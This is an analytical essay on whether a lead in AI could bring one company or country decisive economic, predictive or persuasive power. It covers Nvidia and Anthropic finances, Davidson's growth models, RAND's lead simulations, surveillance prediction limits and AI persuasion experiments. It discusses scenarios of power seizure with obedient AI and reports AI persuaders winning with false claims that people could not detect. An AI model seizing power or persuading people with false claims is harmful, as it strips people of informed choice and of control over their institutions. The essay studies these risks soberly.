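The company with profits like a monopolist's is Nvidia, which sells chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, meaning that the goods it sold for $100 cost it about $25. Its net income was $65.3 billion, nearly four times Anthropic's entire revenue.

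Nvidia is also reserving the parts its competitors need. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly because of long-term contracts for memory.

However, a dominant chip seller may not want a dominant AI company, because a single large customer could bargain down chip prices. Vipra and Korinek report that Nvidia gave the cloud company CoreWeave preferential access to chips to make the cloud market more competitive. Nvidia's customer base is also broadening. Its sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 71 per cent over the year, while its sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses grew by 195 per cent.

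AI developers are also trying to depend less on Nvidia. Anthropic has committed about $161 billion to equipment leases linked to Broadcom. It plans to spend a further $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with AMD. A 2024 estimate put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at 98 per cent, but that category excludes Google's chips, so the figure overstates Nvidia's share of AI computing as a whole.

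Few newcomers could match such spending. Anthropic's spending commitments total $895 billion, including about $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit and about $110 billion to Amazon. Google and SpaceX also build models, so Anthropic depends on its competitors for much of its computing. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that the owners of cloud computing would benefit from the boom in data centres even if AI disappointed. It also said that AI had no profitable uses, which now looks wrong, but its point about the cloud owners does not depend on that claim, because they are paid whichever model customers prefer.

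Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust like those of the railways, unless regulators act first. After the financial panic of 1893, bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised bankrupt American railways into a few large systems. The new owners bought still-useful tracks cheaply. Data centres could change hands in the same way, although chips go out of date much faster than rails.

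Shetti and Basil's *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit* quotes a warning in Anthropic's own filing that some suppliers rely on outside finance to buy chips. If that finance ran out, the computing Anthropic had contracted for could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against $70 billion of commitments due within a year, so it could survive a short crisis. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would be safer still, because they have large incomes from other businesses. In 2024, when money was plentiful, Microsoft hired most of the staff of a struggling developer, Inflection AI, as part of a $650 million licensing deal. In a bust, many more developers would end up like Inflection, and a company that had never had the best model might win the market.

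### User data and AI that improves AI

User data is a weaker source of market power in AI than it was in search or social media. Conversations with customers can help train the next model, which attracts more customers, but Korinek and Vipra say that such data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a firm that is behind can benefit more from learning than the leader if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. Private collections such as Google's YouTube videos are harder to replace, particularly now that many websites block AI developers from copying their text. By one count, 79 per cent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI.

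Habit and convenience may matter more. In the third quarter, more than half of Anthropic's customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the past year were using both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications, up from around 30 per cent at the end of 2025. A business that builds its work around several products from one supplier has more to redo if it switches to another.

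The greatest potential source of monopoly is an intelligence explosion that favours one developer. Korinek and Vipra write that the leader could continue to extend its lead only as long as further progress did not become too difficult too quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase. OpenAI and Google also use AI to write code, so this figure is not evidence that Anthropic is pulling away from them.

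### Choosing who may buy the best model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company delayed its wide release. It first gave a preview to a group of organisations so that they could improve their defences, according to the Council on Foreign Relations essay *AI’s Economic Winners*. Anthropic had a good safety reason for this, since the model could have helped criminals break into those organisations' systems, but the decision meant that a private company chose who would be protected first.

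Early access can also be a commercial favour. OpenAI let a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, build on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, which gave them a head start over their competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been an early investor in Stripe, and critics accused OpenAI of cronyism.

Smith argues that security could make the best model far more valuable than the second best. If attackers use a very capable model, a bank needs one at least as good to defend itself, and neither side can settle for a cheaper one. He expects the same in other contests, such as financial trading and lawsuits. For this kind of work, an open-weight model that is four months behind puts little limit on the leader's price, because a bank won't save money by using a model that misses security holes its attackers can find.

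This power is greatest when only one company has such a model, but even a second seller may not help. Smith expected OpenAI to restrict its next model in a similar way, and if both companies refuse the same customers for the same safety reason, those customers have no one else to buy from.

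## One country or company outgrowing the world economy

A company could sell all the world's AI and still be a small part of the world economy. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, less than a thousandth of world output. The stronger form of the second premise is that the leader comes to produce nearly everything, including food, houses and machines.

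An AI leader that wants to outgrow the rest of the world has to behave differently from a monopolist. A monopolist gets rich by selling to everyone who will pay a high price, and the customers gain too, or they wouldn't buy. The leader has to turn many of these customers away, because foreign factories that use its AI will grow as well.

The fullest case for this possibility is Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) by Tom Davidson, who calls it speculative. He argues that economic growth alone might give a country what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, without any aggression. He gives two arguments, one about accelerating growth and the other about resources that nobody yet owns.

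### Growth that depends on size

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same. If one is twice as large as the other, it produces 67 per cent of their combined output now and will still do so in a century.

Davidson argues that AGI would change this by letting an economy manufacture labour. A country can already spend its income on more machines, but it can't quickly add more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could build the equivalent of more workers, and their output would pay for more AGI and robots. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

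The simplest equation for this kind of growth is dY/dt = aY², where Y is output and a is a constant. The proportional growth rate is aY, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The solution is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start. The table uses a = 0.1 and starting outputs of 2 and 1.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
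| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 4.9 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

The leader's output becomes infinite at time 5, just as the follower reaches the size at which the leader started. No real economy could have infinite output, so something would have to slow the growth before then.

Davidson plots the same equation for the United States, China and Britain, but his argument depends only on output eventually doubling every couple of years. Suppose the leader's economy is 50 per cent larger than the follower's and both grow at 3 per cent a year, which puts the follower 14 years behind. If both speed up along the same path, the follower will still be 14 years behind when the leader's output is doubling every two years. Fourteen years will then be about seven doublings, so the leader's economy will be roughly 128 times as large and produce more than 99 per cent of their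 combined output.

The equation also assumes that each economy relies only on its own resources and ideas. If the two instead trade and copy each other so freely that each one's growth rate depends on their combined output, both grow at the rate a(Y₁ + Y₂). Growth still explodes, but the leader's share stays at 67 per cent. Accelerating growth therefore concentrates output only if the leader can keep whatever drives the growth to itself.

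### Getting to half of world output

Davidson treats a trading bloc as the unit that grows, because countries trade with each other. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while the other countries kept trading with each other, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

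He thinks the United States could plausibly pass half of world output after developing AGI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have slightly more than half.

The British comparison is weak support for the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Britain took four centuries, from 1500 to 1900, to go from about 1 per cent of world output to about 8 per cent, which is still far short of half. It is also easier to grow eightfold relative to the world from 1 per cent than from 25 per cent.

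Most forecasts of AI's economic effects are too small to give one country a majority of world output. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence, after the first, in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. It collects estimates of how much AI will add to output, mostly over about ten years, which range from about 1 per cent to 45 per cent. Even if the United States gained the full 45 per cent and the rest of the world gained nothing, the US share of world output would rise only from 25 per cent to about 33 per cent.

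But these estimates assume that AI only partly replaces human labour, and the council excludes AGI from its analysis. It does cite a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task and growth reaches 45 per cent a year. If the United States alone grew at that rate while the rest of the world grew at 3 per cent, it would account for more than half of world output after a little over three years.

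One country is unlikely to have such AI to itself for three years, since today's leads last only months. The council cites a Microsoft finding that seven countries had a model among the best 200, and that Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the United States by 11 months.

A leader with more than half of world output might still depend on the countries it wanted to outgrow. No country can make advanced chips alone, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, in which case the leader's share would not change. He thinks a leader whose economy was about to start doubling every few weeks would accept a short setback, or could withdraw from trade gradually.

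The assumption that everyone suffers equally matters. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the others lost nothing, its share would drop to 33 per cent, and the others could outgrow it.

The members of a bloc could also do the same to each other. If 51 equal partners can leave 49 others behind, then 26 of the 51 can later leave the other 25 behind. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

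### Keeping the technology at home

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that others could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had worked hard to develop. AI technology is also easy to copy. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Rivals could also buy a new robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

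Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. AI's mental work is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are in other countries. An American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots would build the next generation there, and the German government could tax them. An American company might own much of this and grow very large without the American economy outgrowing Germany's.

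Davidson therefore concludes that the leader could pass 99 per cent of world output only if it tried hard to. Its government would have to block profitable sales and accept being poorer for a time. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Alternatively, a small group could seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy. He is unsure whether even a determined effort would stop the technology from spreading.

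One reply to the copying objection is that a copy may be obsolete by the time it is ready. If it takes a year to copy a new kind of robot, and the leader's industry doubles every two months, that industry will be 64 times as large when the copy appears. But rivals with good AI would also copy faster. The reply works only if the leader's AI is far ahead of theirs, so it depends on how long a lead in AI can last.

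A country would find it easier to keep its technology at home if one owner controlled its whole economy. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AGI would remove much of what limits the size of organisations. When monopolies in different industries merge, they can spread their fixed costs and supply each other at cost instead of each adding a mark-up. But firms stop growing partly because their employees have their own aims, and the cost of supervising and coordinating them rises faster than their number. A firm staffed by copies of one AGI, all loyal to the chief executive, would avoid most of that cost.

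Dai suggests that some countries might put all their productive resources under one AGI and out-compete countries that refused. Such an economy would have no rival firms competing to sell its technology to other countries, so it would avoid one of the main ways Davidson describes technology leaking abroad.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion below the post that even perfectly loyal workers need to know the plan, and that communicating a plan across a huge organisation takes a lot of effort. He also pointed out that laws against monopoly already prevent mergers that companies want. Dai answered that each division could run like a separate company with its own accounts, and that rivalry between countries would weaken laws that held an economy back. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are a bigger problem than communication. He still doubted that countries compete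 on efficiency as firms do, because an inefficient country doesn't go out of business.

Dai replied that it would lose bargaining power. He admitted that he was using theory to predict the future, and that the many Western intellectuals who once expected central planning to outperform markets were a warning about doing so. Shah's point about monopoly law makes the scenario more plausible for an authoritarian state than for a company.

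### When an early lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, models when a lead grows or fades. It tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income buys more hardware. Copying and investment by the follower tend to narrow the gaps.

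The simplest case is one in which hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use. Once the initial head start is over, they change as follows:

dx/dt = −px + βz

dz/dt = ρx − qz

Here p and q are the rates at which the two gaps would shrink if left alone, β is how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ is how strongly improvements in the AI widen its use. If p and q are positive, the lead fades when βρ is less than pq and grows when βρ is greater than pq.

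Suppose each gap would shrink by 20 per cent a year on its own, so that pq is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, below pq, and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, above pq, and the lead grows even though copying is no slower. In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up its own improvement. This makes p negative, so the lead always grows.

Scarce hardware can also protect a leader. If the follower can't afford enough chips to use its AI widely, the leader uses its higher income to buy more chips, which give it more experience and better AI.

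Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and head starts of three to 24 months. After 20 simulated years, the leader's income per person was at least 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In about a fifth of runs, the lead was the kind that fades. In the remaining runs, it was the kind that grows, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

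A hundredfold gap in income per person gives the leader 99 per cent of the combined output if the two populations are equal. If the leader had only 4 per cent of the world's people, as the United States does, its share would be about 80 per cent.

Hundredfold gaps were common mostly because of the range of values Sytsma chose. The parameter that determines whether an intelligence explosion occurs was equally likely to take any value from −0.3 to 0.5, and every positive value produced one. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would therefore have had an intelligence explosion. Roughly 78 per cent of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of the others. If an intelligence explosion is unlikely, hundredfold gaps are much less likely than the headline figures suggest.

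The model also has no explicit trade between the two blocs and assumes that AI can do all human work and stays under control. It keeps the strength of each feedback constant, so a growing lead has no limit. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead might settle at a very large but finite size.

Even in this model, the follower usually has some years to respond. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. He also tested a follower that waits until the gap is fivefold and then tries hard to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and construction. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of cases with one.

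### Land, energy and materials

AI can design a factory faster than anyone can build it. Such physical limits matter most for a single company, which would start with a tiny share of the world's buildings and machines.

Davidson imagines a company that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI. To outgrow the world, it would have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. He estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of capital. If the company started with $1 trillion of machinery and had nine months, it would need to double its machinery every month, which would give it $512 trillion. But Davidson estimates one doubling a year just after AGI, which would give the company about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

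He now thinks a company's success is more plausible than this calculation suggests, because AI would be much more capable at the end of an intelligence explosion than when it first reached AGI. He still considers it unlikely. Even the first trillion exceeds all of Anthropic's spending commitments.

Materials could run short as well. The International Energy Agency, cited by the Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that by 2030 data centres could need more than 10 per cent of today's world supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips. Four more doublings would push that demand above today's entire supply. AI might find substitutes or better ways to mine, but new mines would have to open as fast as the factories.

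Davidson's argument about unclaimed resources partly addresses such limits. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that expanded into space would have far more energy to use. This would raise its share of world output only if it could keep others out. If a country with 60 per cent of world output took 60 per cent of the new resources, its share would stay the same.

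Space matters more for how long a dominant position could last. Suppose a country had 90 per cent of world output because of better technology. Others would eventually catch up once its technology reached the limits of what is possible, but they could not if it had already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources.

Other countries might blockade or attack the leader long before then, which Davidson sets aside. A leader that still needed foreign minerals and chip-making machines would be vulnerable to an embargo. A larger economy also doesn't guarantee that other countries will obey. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate to Russia.

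### Britain's lost lead

Britain nearly monopolised the most advanced industries in the nineteenth century, but it was never close to outgrowing the world economy. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that British factories supplied about two-thirds of the output of the new mechanised industries in the 1850s. The United Kingdom had only 19.9 per cent of world manufacturing in 1860, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. Its share rose to 22.9 per cent in 1880 but fell to 18.5 per cent by 1900, when the United States had 23.6 per cent.

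Britain's share of industrial production fell more steeply, from 31.8 per cent in 1870 to 14.0 per cent in 1913, while the American share rose from 23.3 to 35.8 per cent, according to figures reproduced by Fordham University.

Britain had tried to keep its advantage by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Sytsma thinks the technology spread anyway because the underlying economic forces favoured catching up. This supports Davidson's view that technology is hard to contain, although a modern government can monitor its workers and ports far better than a nineteenth-century one could.

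British industry kept growing even as Britain lost its lead. On Bairoch's index of industrialisation per person, reproduced by Macmillan, Britain rose from 64 in 1860 to 115 in 1913. Over the same period, the United States rose from 21 to 126 and Germany from 15 to 85, while China fell from 4 to 3 and India from 3 to 2. A leader in AI might likewise leave most of the world far behind and still face a few strong rivals.

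In 1913 the United States was only about 10 per cent more industrialised per person than Britain, but its share of world industrial production was more than two and a half times as large, mainly because it had many more people. A country with AGI and capable robots could manufacture workers, so a small population would limit it much less than it limited Britain, but any rival that obtained the same technology could do the same.

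## Predicting individuals and states

The third premise is that a lead in AI gives the leader predictive power. Turchin and Denkenberger suggested that a secret service could use AI to play geopolitics like a board game, because AI already beats people at several board games. But in chess both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. A secret service has none of these advantages when it faces a foreign government.

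Their other idea, mining a whole society's data, conflates knowing about people, predicting what they will do and changing what they do. A government may know that a man lost his job in March, that his brother is in prison and that he has installed an encrypted messaging app. It still has to predict whether he will join a protest in June and, if he intends to, change his mind or stop him.

### How predictable a life is

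The best-known test of how well data predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They gave 160 teams survey data on American children and their families from birth to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including layoffs and evictions.

The share of correct answers is a misleading score for such predictions. Only 6 per cent of the families in the training data went through an eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, so someone who predicted no evictions would be right 94 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often use a measure called R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average for every family. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.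 The best entries in the Challenge did only modestly better than a simple model that used four facts about each family.

The six outcomes do not seem to have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, which means the typical error was only about 1.5 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median gain in R² over a model that used a single fact was 0.01.

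Some outcomes were much easier to predict, but most of them change slowly. Predictions scored highest, at 0.63, for whether the child's parents were married to each other, followed by 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income.

A government has far more data than a survey of families conducted every few years. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, used Danish state records on about six million people, with daily entries on health, work, income and addresses. Their model, life2vec, treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. It predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was 11 per cent better than the older methods they tried. They concluded that accurate predictions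 about individuals are possible, but that conclusion is generous given the score. Predicting death is also a poor test of predicting political behaviour, because medical records contain direct warnings of death.

A more recent contest tested this kind of model on a personal decision. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some had state records on the whole population, and others had a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

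The best model using state records found 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of those it picked out had one. A version of life2vec and a language model trained on written life histories both did slightly worse than an older method based on decision trees. The best survey model found 66 per cent, and 91 per cent of those it picked out had a child. Births were more common in the survey group, which made them easier to predict, but the survey model still did at least as well as the state-records model after Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this.

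The small survey did so well mainly because it included a question about whether people intended to have a child. A model that used only the answers to that question beat most of the entries. State records on millions of people lacked this information, and their size did not make up for it. Asking people about their intentions would be less useful to a government looking for dissidents, who have good reason to lie.

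More records of the same kind would not have helped much either, since the gains became marginal after about 100,000 people. Newer methods may use data better. *LifeSentence* (2026) adapts an existing language model to life histories and outperformed traditional models on a set of 18 tasks with data on only about 65,000 people. If so, small states and companies could make such predictions, though the Dutch result is a reason to withhold judgment until the method is tested on the same people and outcomes.

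### Simulated people

A government might build a copy of a person and ask it questions, rather than predict a single event. In 2024, Park and colleagues built such copies of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours, and a language model then answered survey questions as if it were that person. In the widely quoted result, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats, the copies matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

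A revised version of the study shows that this figure is less impressive than it sounds. The revision, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports the following results for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
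|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Everyone gives the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, plus training on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75 per cent on roughly the measure that produced the 85 per cent. The interviews still add information, and a fifth of the transcript gave most of the benefit. A state that recorded someone's phone calls might get as much information without an interview.

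The copies did badly at predicting behaviour. Participants played five games with real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with someone else. No copy built from prompts predicted their choices better than guessing the average choice, and adding the interviews didn't help. People were fairly consistent when they played again two weeks later, so their choices were predictable in principle. The copies tended to choose whatever earned the most money, which real people often don't do.

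Another approach is to train a model directly on behaviour. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. It could predict the choices of people who were not in its training data. This is progress on the weakness that Park and colleagues found, but choosing between two gambles in a laboratory is very different from deciding whether to join a strike.

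Groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that correctly predicts which way groups differ in their opinions 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographic facts. The system needs no interviews and runs on a laptop.

Groups can be easier to predict than their members because individual errors cancel out. Suppose each of 10,000 people has a 10 per cent chance of joining a protest and they all decide independently. The best guess about each person is that they will stay at home, which will be wrong for about 1,000 of them. But the crowd will number between 940 and 1,060 about 95 per cent of the time.

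People don't decide independently, however, which makes unrest much harder to forecast than opinion. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot unprompted, another will riot once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The whole crowd riots. But if the person who was waiting for one rioter waits for two instead, the first person riots alone. The two crowds are almost identical, so no opinion survey would tell them apart. In a dictatorship people also hide how ready they are to act, sometimes even from their friends.

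### Finding a few plotters

A government that fears a coup or a bombing has to find a small number of people in a large population. Suppose 1,000 of its 10 million people are plotters, and it has a test that correctly identifies 99 per cent of plotters and correctly clears 99 per cent of everyone else. The test finds 990 of the plotters, but it also flags about 100,000 of the 9,999,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are plotters.

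| Accuracy of the test, both ways | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 990 | about 100,000 | 1 in 102 |
| 99.9% | 999 | about 10,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 1 in 2 |

None of the studies above came close to 99 per cent accuracy. The best Dutch model based on state records correctly identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child and 91 per cent of those who did not. A test for plotters with the same accuracy would find 640 of them and flag about 900,000 innocent people. Finding real plotters would be harder, because the Dutch researchers had hundreds of thousands of births to learn from, and few countries have had more than a few dozen plots.

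A second test would help greatly if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. If it were also 99 per cent accurate, testing the 101,000 flagged people again would leave about 980 plotters and 1,000 innocent people. But different methods tend to be wrong about the same people. The five best Dutch models using state records all missed the same 21 per cent of the people who had a child, and all wrongly predicted a child for the same 9,724 people. If one program flags someone as a plotter, perhaps because of travel abroad and large cash withdrawals, the next program will probably flag them too.

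How much these false alarms matter depends on what the government does to the people it flags. A court that needs proof can't convict someone on a one-in-a-hundred chance that they are a plotter. The police can use the same list to narrow their search from 10 million people to 101,000, whom they can then watch more closely. A government willing to punish innocent people could detain all 101,000 and catch nearly every plotter. Many of the people whom the flagging system in Xinjiang picked out were innocent and were punished anyway.

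### Forecasting world events

AI has improved much faster at forecasting world events than at predicting individual lives. ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions, uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent for something that happens scores 0.04, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in 2024 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. The best AI scored 0.136, or 0.122 if it could see the human crowd's forecast.

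In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. Parity means that the two are statistically indistinguishable, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth.

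Metaculus also runs a match between its ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie. The score was −20 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap could easily be due to chance, though four professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot.

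AI is now about as good as the best people at questions of this kind, and far cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. A foreign ministry with a good AI forecaster could ask about every cabinet, border and currency in the world each morning. Earlier research, also described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as reliable as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Any government that buys the new systems may get a similar improvement.

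Any government can buy AI forecasters, which weakens the case that the winner of an AI race would have unique foresight. The best ones come from small companies such as Mantic and Preseen, and according to Astral Codex Ten, general models like ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them. A company with a much better unreleased model might forecast better than any of these, but nobody outside the company would know by how much.

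To dominate other states, a government also has to predict what will happen if it acts in a certain way. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on questions with an "if" in them. Experts there told Astral Codex Ten that they think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, but they expect gradual improvement.

A correct conditional prediction may still be a poor guide to action. Suppose that war follows in 30 per cent of cases where one country imposes sanctions on another, and in 5 per cent of cases where it doesn't. Hostility between the countries may cause both the sanctions and the wars, so these figures don't show that sanctions cause war. A government deciding whether to impose sanctions needs to know what difference they would make. A chess program playing against itself can return to a position and try a different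 move, but nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened if a government had made the opposite choice.

AI developers can imitate part of this practice. They give an AI forecaster only the information available on some past date, have it predict what came next, compare its prediction with what happened, and adjust its instructions. They can repeat this because the AI, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the answer. This should improve forecasts, but it shows only the consequences of moves that somebody made.

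In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had also built a chatbot that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign leaders. This might help an analyst prepare for a meeting. But the copies that Park and colleagues built were based on two hours of private interviews and still could not predict choices with a few dollars at stake. A foreign president's speeches are a worse source than a private interview, because he gives them to impress or mislead an audience that includes the CIA. The agency also needs to predict one particular leader, so it can't reduce its errors by averaging over many people.

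### Limits that better AI would remove

Better AI should remove the limits on prediction that come from leaving information unused. Governments have long collected more calls, messages and camera footage than their staff could read or watch, and AI can go through all of it. Combining sources also helps: Sivak and colleagues raised the best survey model's score from 0.63 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect, by adding the predictions from Dutch state records. Above all, a system that listened to private conversations could learn people's intentions, which those records lacked. It would work best on people who talked freely because they didn't know it was listening.

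Better prediction would not remove chance. Sivak and colleagues estimated how well anyone could predict births with perfect knowledge of people's ages, partners and plans. Chance in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception would still limit the best possible survey score to between 0.86 and 0.94, compared with the winning team's 0.76. Predictions could therefore improve a lot before chance became the main obstacle, at least over three years. They think the true ceiling is probably lower, because they left out chance events in relationships, health and work.

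Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. If the police expect a protest in the main square and close the square, the organisers will move it. The police could use better AI to try to predict that reaction as well, and keeping forecasts secret delays the problem. But a government that acts on its forecasts gradually reveals what it can foresee, and people learn what to avoid.

A rival can go further and make itself unpredictable on purpose. If a smuggler tosses a coin to choose between two border crossings, a guard who can watch only one will pick the right crossing half the time, however intelligent the guard's AI is. States can similarly randomise the routes of missile submarines and the timing of inspections, but they can't randomise everything. An army that is going to invade needs weeks to gather near the border, where satellites can see it.

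Predicting well is much less of an advantage when rivals have the same tools. *Foresight Arena* estimates that an AI can beat a busy prediction market by only about 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier scale, since the price already reflects what other skilled traders know. Large gains are still possible for some, as one AI developer had by September turned $35 into $1.94 million on such a market in seven months, but those gains should shrink as more traders use equally good AI. A winner whose rivals were years behind would not face this limit, so the value of foresight depends on the size of the lead.

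### From prediction to persuasion

AI is now better than skilled people at changing minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AIs and human persuaders tried to change the views of 6,923 people on British policies or get them to donate to charity. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. A conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. The AIs shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

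The AIs won mostly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

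AI can also change what people do. In one experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour too. Hackenburg and colleagues say related research found that the fact-heavy style that works best for changing opinions works less well for prompting political action, so a shift in someone's opinion is a poor guide to whether they will act.

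Most of the persuasive effect fades. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months and found that the AIs' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had disappeared, and so had any effect on a new decision to donate.

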